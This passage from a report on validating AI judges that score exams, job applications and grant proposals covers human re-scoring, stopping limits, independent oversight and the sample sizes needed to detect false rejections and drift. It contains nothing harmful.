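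Human readers score only about a quarter of answers, but they had given the original score in 42% of the cases where a score rose in 2026. Many of the answers they score are difficult, so this does not show that they are worse than the engine. The state never lowers a score after a request, so the results cannot show where the engine or the readers were too generous.

Appeals are more useful for showing where to investigate. In 2025, about 70% of the third-grade tests that Texas re-scored received higher scores, compared with 28% of all re-scored tests. In Dallas, nearly 40% of the re-scored third-grade tests gained at least four points out of ten. A gap that large deserves an investigation, which could start by re-scoring a random sample of third-grade tests that had not been appealed. If many of those scores also rose, the problem would extend well beyond the appealed tests.

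Corrections also have to reach the final decision. According to the local school district, Texas raised the overall ratings of six Arlington schools in December 2025 because its original calculations had left out re-scored tests (Arlington ISD, 2025). A fellowship programme that finds a false rejection after awarding all 50 places has none left for that applicant, so it should keep a few places or some money in reserve.

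### Deciding in advance when to stop

The programme should decide in advance which results require action and what that action is, because the people responsible for an AI judge will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The limits below are invented.

| Result | What the programme does |
|---|---|
| The AI judge and the panel differ by more than half the scale on one application | Staff look for a technical fault |
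| An update moves more than 5% of the test applications across the cut-off | The programme keeps the old version until the panel has checked the new one |
| The panel's readings suggest more than 20 deserving rejections | The panel reads every rejection in the score range where it found them |
| The AI judge scores one group more than 0.15 standard deviations below the panel | The panel re-scores everyone in that group |
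| The programme passes two limits in one round, or cannot explain a serious fault | The programme stops using the AI judge, and the panel decides the round |

The first rule exists because averages can hide rare but serious faults. In Massachusetts, a temporary technical problem gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 exam essays, according to Briefly's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. A teacher noticed the problem, and one essay's score rose from 0 to 6 out of 7. The state has people re-score 10% of essays by students in grades 3 to 8, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. If people had re-scored a random 10% of all 750,000 essays during the fault, they would have read about 140 of the affected ones. Even 140 wrong scores among 75,000 would lower the rate of agreement by less than 0.2 percentage points, far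 too little to break a limit like Texas's. To catch the fault, someone would have to look at the individual essays where the human and AI scores differed widely.

Another weakness of Texas's limits for short answers is that they depend on how well people agree with each other. On one fourth-grade question, two readers gave the same score only 68% of the time, so the engine could have passed the agreement test by matching people 63% of the time. A selection programme should also set a minimum level of agreement between its panel members. If they fall below it, the programme should retrain them before drawing any conclusions about the AI judge.

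Tighter limits catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms, especially when the panel reads few applications. A false alarm may mean a few days of extra reading for the programme. Stopping the AI judge is much more disruptive and is realistic only if enough trained people are available to take over, so an institution that has disbanded its panel will find it hard to stop, however bad the results are.

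### When the panel predicts worse than the AI judge

Human scores may be the wrong standard if the AI judge predicts performance better than people do. In Avery and colleagues' study, the recruiters' scores added almost nothing to the AI judge's predictions. An employer that followed Texas's rule of letting the human score stand would have replaced better scores with worse ones.

The Texas rule makes sense for an exam, where the aim is to give the mark a trained reader would give under the scoring guide. Even so, when Texas school districts cited their successful re-scoring requests in a lawsuit, Chief Justice Scott Brister replied that re-scoring can show whether a machine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'", according to News-Journal. Employers can sometimes find out which judgment was right by seeing how the people they hire do in the job.

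If outcomes show that the AI judge is better than the human reader, the employer should stop treating each disagreement as the AI judge's mistake. Where their scores differ widely, a third reader could look for a specific fact that either the AI judge or the human reader missed. If there is none, the AI judge's score could stand.

The employer would still need the human readings. The AI judge's good record comes from past applicants and perhaps an older model, so it can go out of date like any other validation. Recruiters can help reveal a change even though they predict less accurately than the AI judge. If their correlation with its scores stays close to 0.43 for three rounds and then drops to 0.2, something has probably changed. People can also catch obvious faults, such as a score based on the wrong person's CV.

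A drop in the AI judge's agreement with a weaker panel should therefore start an investigation. A drop in how well it predicts outcomes, or a clear technical fault, is a better reason to stop using it.

### Who pays and who runs the checks

The institution should pay for the checks out of what it saves by using an AI judge. The remaining savings can still be large. Texas expected full human scoring to cost an extra $15–20 million a year, and its mixed system saved about $9.8 million from 2023 to 2024, according to The Austin Chronicle, even though people still scored more than a quarter of the answers.

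Small institutions would have to check a larger share of their applications. An employer with 60 applications a year would need its panel to read most of them to learn much about the AI judge. At ten minutes each, one person could read all 60 in ten hours, so the employer would do better not to let the AI judge decide alone.

Applicants should not have to pay to appeal. Texas charges $50 to re-score an answer unless the score changes. Ben Jones, a Dallas principal whose students mostly come from low-income families, thought their parents were unlikely to take that risk, according to a Dallas Morning News story carried by News-Journal. Fees would also distort the evidence from appeals, because the appeals would come mainly from applicants who could afford to lose the money.

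Finding someone independent enough to run the checks is harder. The supplier wants to keep its customer, and the manager who bought the AI judge wants to have made a good choice. In Texas, Cambium supplies the engine and also wrote the evaluation of it, although the state directed the work and had a technical advisory committee. A member of a committee that advises the state on its exams also gave expert evidence for the state in the lawsuit. None of this makes the results wrong, and Cambium published detailed figures that let outsiders find weaknesses. But an institution shouldn't rely on a supplier's willingness to report bad news.

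The "la Caixa" Foundation used one company as its technical partner and another to review the process. Newman-Griffis and colleagues recommend that funders also have a dedicated body to oversee their use of AI. For the fellowship programme, this body could draw the sample, hold the test applications and receive the panel's scores directly. It would need the authority to stop the AI judge without asking the manager whose budget depends on the judge. Two funders could also have their panels score samples of each other's applications. This would help reveal habits that all the members of one panel share, but applicants would have to know who might read their work.

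Publishing results makes it easier to trust checks by people who are not fully independent. For these checks, funders could adopt a standard Stafford describes, choosing the main measure and the analysis before an experiment and committing to publish the results whatever the outcome. A funder that did this could not report its agreement rate only in years when it was high.

### Keeping people able to judge

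A validation scheme gradually weakens itself if it leaves people too little judging to do. The Austin Chronicle reported that Texas hired almost 10,000 fewer readers in 2024 than the roughly 15,000 it had used the year before. The Texas Tribune gives much lower numbers, from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000, but the cut was about two-thirds in both accounts. Some of the people who lost this work will forget how to do it, and fewer new readers will learn.

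Good results can also lead institutions to reduce human checking. Around 2016, New Jersey began having one person and one machine score each piece of student writing, with a second person added if the scores differed widely. The state later moved away from having a person read every piece, GovTech reports. On Texas's exam for students learning English, people scored between 17% and 23% of answers over six years before the share reached 25%, according to The Texas Tribune. An institution that wants to keep its human readers should set in its rules a minimum share of cases they must read, so that nobody can reduce it just because a year has gone well.

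The kind of applications people read matters as well as the number. Only about a third of the answers sent to human readers in Texas in 2024 were part of the random sample. The rest were unusual or had low confidence values. Someone who reads mostly difficult or strange applications may lose their sense of what an ordinary one looks like. The fellowship programme should therefore give every panel member a mixture of ordinary and unusual applications, and test them each year on applications with agreed scores.

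The panel could also judge a random 100 of the 1,000 applications from start to finish without AI. This would give its members practice at both scoring applicants and choosing between good ones, and newer members could learn alongside experienced ones. It would also keep a working alternative in place in case the programme has to stop using the AI judge.

Research funders have another reason to keep people reading proposals. Newman-Griffis and colleagues point out that peer review helps to maintain, and sometimes change, what researchers accept as good research, and they do not think AI systems can do this. Reviewers who read many new proposals may notice that a method has become outdated or that a new kind of project deserves support. If they stop reading, the funder's written standard will slowly become outdated, and an AI judge that applies it perfectly could still choose the wrong projects.

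## How many human reviews validation needs

Suppose a research funder receives 10,000 applications a year in four equal rounds. Its AI judge rejects 8,000 without human review, and a panel of three people reads the other 2,000. To validate the AI judge, the funder has people re-read some of the rejected applications without seeing the AI's scores. How many they must read depends on whether the funder wants to find rare false rejections, estimate the average quality of the rejected applications, compare groups or detect drift.

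### Rare false rejections

The funder picks 300 of the year's 8,000 rejections at random, and its readers agree with all 300. There could still be false rejections among the 7,700 that nobody re-read. If a share p of all rejections were wrong, the chance of finding none in 300 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The funder can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the rejections, or about 80, were wrong. Dividing 3 by the number of rejections re-read gives approximately the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

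Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases does not prove a drug is free of the side effect, and that it matters how thoroughly researchers looked. Similarly, reviewers who skim 300 applications will find few false rejections, however many there are.

The bound rises quickly if the readers do find errors.

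| False rejections found in 300 | Best estimate for all 8,000 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 27 | 126 |
| 3 | 80 | 205 |
| 10 | 267 | 447 |

Lowering the bound takes many more readings. If reviewers found no errors, 600 readings would lower it to 40 people, and 3,000 would lower it to eight.

Even if only 1% of the applications an AI judge rejects meet the funder's standard, they can be a large share of all the applications that meet it. If 400 of the 2,000 applications the panel reads meet the standard, and so do 80 that the AI judge rejected, it missed 80 of 480, or one in six.

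Lawyers have a similar problem when they use software to find relevant documents for a lawsuit. They can sample the unread documents to estimate what the software missed. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. But *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall, the share of relevant documents that the search finds.

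For example, if the funder re-read 2,399 rejections and found 24 wrong, it would estimate that the AI judge had wrongly rejected 80 people and let through 83% of the deserving applicants. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 88%, a much wider margin than two points. Many funders also could not draw a sample that large. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) had only 959 proposals from a national programme to study.

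### Readers who disagree or make mistakes

The bound also depends on what counts as a false rejection. Suppose the readers agree with 294 of the 300 rejections but split over the other six. The upper bound is 80 people if the funder counts none of the six as wrong, and 313 if it counts all six. The funder should have these cases settled, through discussion or another reading, before it calculates the bound.

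Discussion won't reveal false rejections that every reader misses. If readers recognise only 70% of them, finding none in 300 leaves room for about 114 false rejections instead of 80. Readers can also object to rejections that were correct. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain a formula that epidemiologists use to correct for both kinds of mistake in medical tests:

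true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the funder, sensitivity is the share of false rejections that its readers recognise, and specificity is the share of correct rejections that they accept. Suppose the readers object to 12 of the 300 rejections, or 4%, and their sensitivity is 70%. If their specificity is 97%, the true rate of false rejections is about 1.5%, or 119 people. If it is 99%, the true rate is about 4.3%, or 348 people.

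A small uncertainty about the readers can therefore matter more than anything the funder learns about the AI judge. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of a group of pregnant women tested positive for HIV, and correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%. But the corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because specificity was estimated from only 32 people.

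The funder could test its readers on past applications that a larger panel had discussed at length. But no test can confirm whether a proposal deserved funding the way a laboratory test can confirm whether someone has HIV, so the correction would be only as good as the larger panel's judgement.

### Estimating an average from a few human scores

The funder may also want to know what average score people would give the 2,000 applications rejected in each round. If this average rises, the AI judge may have started to reject better applications. The AI judge has already scored all 2,000, and its scores can reduce the number people need to read to estimate the average.

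Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, sets out a two-stage design for this. The AI judge scores everything, people score a random part, and the human scores correct the AI scores. For an average, Kim's estimator works out as:

θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ [mᵢ + (δᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − mᵢ)]

- θ̂ is the estimated average human score for all the applications.
- N is the number of applications the AI judge scores, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.
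- mᵢ is the human score predicted for application i from its AI score.
- Yᵢ is the actual human score, if there is one.
- δᵢ is 1 if a person scored the application and 0 if not.
- πᵢ is the chance that the funder selected the application for human scoring.

If every application has the same chance of being sampled, this means adding the average error in the human sample to the average prediction. For example, if the predictions average 3.2 out of 6 and people score the sampled applications 0.3 points higher than predicted, the estimate is about 3.5. The correction can be large. In one of the EPSRC calls that Thelwall and colleagues studied, Gemma's scores averaged 4.70 and the reviewers' averaged 4.37.

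The estimate remains sound even if the predictions are poor, because the funder knows each application's chance of selection. Poor predictions only make it less precise. To plan the sample, let T be the number of human scores that would give the desired precision without an AI judge. Let σ² be the variance of human scores, and R² the share of that variance that the AI judge explains. When every application has the same chance π of selection, the design reaches the target if:

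σ²/T = (σ²/N) × [1 + ((1 − π)/π)(1 − R²)]

The left side is the variance that the funder will accept in its estimate. On the right, σ²/N is the variance if people scored everything, and the rest is the penalty for relying on AI scores where there are no human ones. The number of human scores, n, equals πN, so solving for n gives:

n = T(1 − R²) / (1 − TR²/N)

Suppose the funder wants an estimate as precise as one based on 200 human scores. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points on a six-point scale, roughly as in the UKRI data, the margin of error is about ±0.11 points. With 2,000 AI scores and an R² (the squared correlation between AI and human scores) of 0.70, people need to score only 65 applications. The table shows how this number changes with the correlation.

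| Correlation | R² | Human scores needed instead of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.70 | 65 |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 125 |
| 0.43, as for the AI judge and recruiters in Avery and colleagues' study | 0.18 | 167 |
| 0.26, as for Gemma and the UKRI reviewers' average scores | 0.07 | 188 |

With an AI judge like Gemma, the funder would save only 12 of the 200 human scores. More AI scores would hardly help, because the number of human scores needed (n) can never fall below T(1 − R²), where T is the 200 scores needed without AI and R is the correlation between AI and human scores. That minimum is 186 when the correlation is 0.26 (an R² of about 0.07) and 60 when R² is 0.70.

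Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses the same relationship and suggests aiming for an R² of at least 0.4. Arawjo considers an AI judge with an R² below 0.2 not worth using for this purpose. The last two AI judges in the table fall below 0.2. But the one in the recruitment study predicted careers better than the recruiters did, so a low R² can also reflect poor human scoring.

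### What the calculation takes for granted

Kim's method treats human scores as the standard, so it reproduces any prejudice the readers share. Kim notes that the method also does not solve the problem of inconsistent raters. Arawjo recommends having people score everything if they would not agree substantially with one another, and UKRI's reviewers fall far short of substantial agreement.

The estimate of 188 applications is also optimistic. It uses the correlation with the average of several reviewers, so each application would need several readings. With one reviewer per application, the correlation falls to 0.19 and the number of applications needed rises to 194. The correlation may be lower still among rejected applications, which are closer in quality.

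The R² has to come from an earlier trial, which may have overstated it. If the funder plans for 0.70 and the true value is 0.50, its 65 human scores will be worth about 126 instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The funder must also choose the applications for human review at random, and Arawjo advises against using them to adjust the AI judge, since the judge would then look better on those applications than on the rest.

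The average score can be accurate even when individual applicants' scores are wrong, because scores that are too low and too high can cancel out. The funder therefore still needs to look for false rejections, even if the average is very precise.

### Groups that the AI judge scores less reliably

An AI judge may match human scores closely for some applications and poorly for others. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 applications, in which R² is 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. To reach the precision of 200 human scores, people need to score at least 94 applications, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. A poorly chosen split of 150 and 45 requires 195 scores for the same precision.

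When human scores vary equally in both groups, the design that needs the fewest human scores samples each group at a rate proportional to √(1 − R²). In Kim's example, √0.7 is nearly twice √0.2, so people score nearly twice as many from the second group. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 102 scores, which is only modestly more. Kim finds savings of up to 12.9% when the AI judge is much more reliable for one group, but barely 2% when the difference is moderate.

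This design gives the most precise overall average, but it is the wrong choice if the funder wants to know how the AI judge treats a small group. Suppose 400 of the 8,000 rejected applicants are non-native speakers of English. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 of them. Even if all 15 rejections were correct, up to 18% of the group's rejections, or about 72 people, could still be wrong. That is nearly as many as the upper bound of 80 wrong rejections among all 8,000 applicants.

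The rule of three also works within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If the funder re-read 100 of the group's 400 rejections and found none wrong, the upper bound on wrong rejections would fall to 3%, or 12 people. The funder would need a sample of this size from every group it wanted to check, although an applicant in two groups can count towards both.

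Comparing groups by their AI scores alone costs almost nothing, but it can show differences that aren't real. Arawjo simulated such comparisons with tests that should wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. In one case with yes-or-no verdicts, they did so about 37% of the time, even though the AI judge agreed closely with people (kappa of 0.81). The AI judge's errors can differ between groups, and with thousands of scores, even a small difference in errors looks like a real difference between applicants.

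The remedy is to correct each group's AI scores with human scores from that group. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human scores per group. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that correcting an AI judge's bias requires human-scored examples, and shows that the corrected results can sometimes be more precise than human scores alone.

### Noticing drift without too many false alarms

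Factories use control charts to notice when a process changes. The funder could do the same by having people re-read 75 rejections each round and plotting the share they consider wrong. Suppose the usual share is 4%, or three in 75. The standard chart sets its limit three standard errors above this, so nine or more rejections considered wrong would trigger an alarm.

If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.3% per round. The average number of rounds until an alarm is 1 divided by the chance of an alarm in each round, as Ontario Tech University's *statistical quality control tipsheet* explains, so the funder would have a false alarm about once every 80 years. But if the share of wrong rejections doubled to 8%, the chance of an alarm would be only 14% per round, and the funder would take an average of seven rounds, or nearly two years, to notice.

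Such strict limits come from manufacturing, where false alarms are expensive and disruptive, according to Auburn University. For the funder, a false alarm would only mean some extra reading, while a missed change would mean applicants lose their grants. With a limit of two standard errors, seven wrong rejections would trigger the alarm. The funder would then have a false alarm about once every eight years and notice the doubling after two or three rounds on average.

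The limit for acceptable performance can also vary with the difficulty of the sample. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix tested an AI judge that checks short explanations of why Netflix recommends a show. Each week, at least three people rated about 300 explanations, including some the AI judge had rejected. Netflix compared the AI judge and each rater with the majority verdict. It issued an alert if the AI judge did worse than the average rater by more than two standard deviations of the raters' results.

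This avoids blaming the AI judge for a hard week, but like Texas's limits, it is easier to pass when the raters are inconsistent. With only three raters, the standard deviation is also very uncertain. The AI judge never crossed the limit during the five-week trial, but the weekly reading was still useful because people noticed problems that the agreement figures didn't show, such as explanations that met every criterion but were confusing.

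Checking more often catches changes sooner but makes false alarms more likely. Four independent tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran an ordinary test after every new observation and got false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative is a sequential test, which keeps its false-alarm rate however often one looks. The AI judge regularly re-scores items from a fixed set that people have already scored, and each result updates a running measure of evidence, E, which starts at 1:

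new E = old E × [1 + λ(q − g)]

Here g is the AI score minus the human score, q is the average of that difference when monitoring began (both rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and λ is a weight chosen before seeing the result. If the AI judge has not changed, g equals q on average and E does not tend to grow. If the judge has become harsher, g tends to be lower than q and E grows. A second measure with the sign reversed detects leniency. If nothing has changed, the chance that one such measure ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. Monitoring five criteria in both directions takes ten measures, so the threshold must rise to 100 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at no more than 10%.

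Li tested this on ratings of AI assistants' answers and of summaries. Partway through, Li replaced the AI judge with a slightly more lenient model. The table shows how often the test detected the change.

| Size of fixed set | How often the AI judge re-scored an item | Detected, answers | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | After every 20 new items | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | After every 8 | 62% | 38% |
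| 200 | After every 5 | 100% | 83% |

With the largest set, detection typically took about 500 to 550 new items. If the funder got similar results, it could notice such a change before the AI judge had finished a quarter of a round of 2,500 applications. The funder still needs its readers and the slower chart to detect a change in the applicants.

### Adding up the hours

Suppose each reading takes 20 minutes and three people read each application that goes to the panel. Without the AI judge, the panel would need 10,000 hours a year to read the funder's 10,000 applications. With it, the panel needs 2,000 hours to read the applications that pass, and validation adds the hours below.

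| Validation work in the first year | Human readings | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Re-read 300 random rejections, 75 per round | 900 | 300 |
| Re-read 85 more rejections from each of two small groups | 510 | 170 |
| Score 200 applications for the fixed test set | 600 | 200 |
| Train readers and settle disagreements | – | 80 |
| Total | 2,010 | 750 |

The 75 readings per round are enough both to search for false rejections and to estimate average quality, as long as the AI judge's R² is about 0.70. If its correlation with people is only 0.26, the funder needs 188 readings per round to estimate average quality, which adds 452 hours a year. Validation then takes about 1,200 hours, still only 15% of the 8,000 that the AI judge saves, so the time required is a poor reason for a large funder to skip it.

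One person could also check all 8,000 rejections in 400 hours, at three minutes each. The panel's work, the full validation and these checks would together take 3,150 hours, less than a third of what a full panel needs. Letting the AI judge reject applicants without these checks would save the funder only 400 hours a year. The funder could test whether three minutes is enough to catch false rejections by using the 300 rejections that its panel re-reads.

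Small institutions save much less, because the number of readings depends mainly on the precision they want. A fellowship programme with 800 rejections would have to re-read about 250 of them, and find none wrong, to show that no more than 1% were wrong. That is nearly a third of its rejections, compared with less than 4% for the larger funder.
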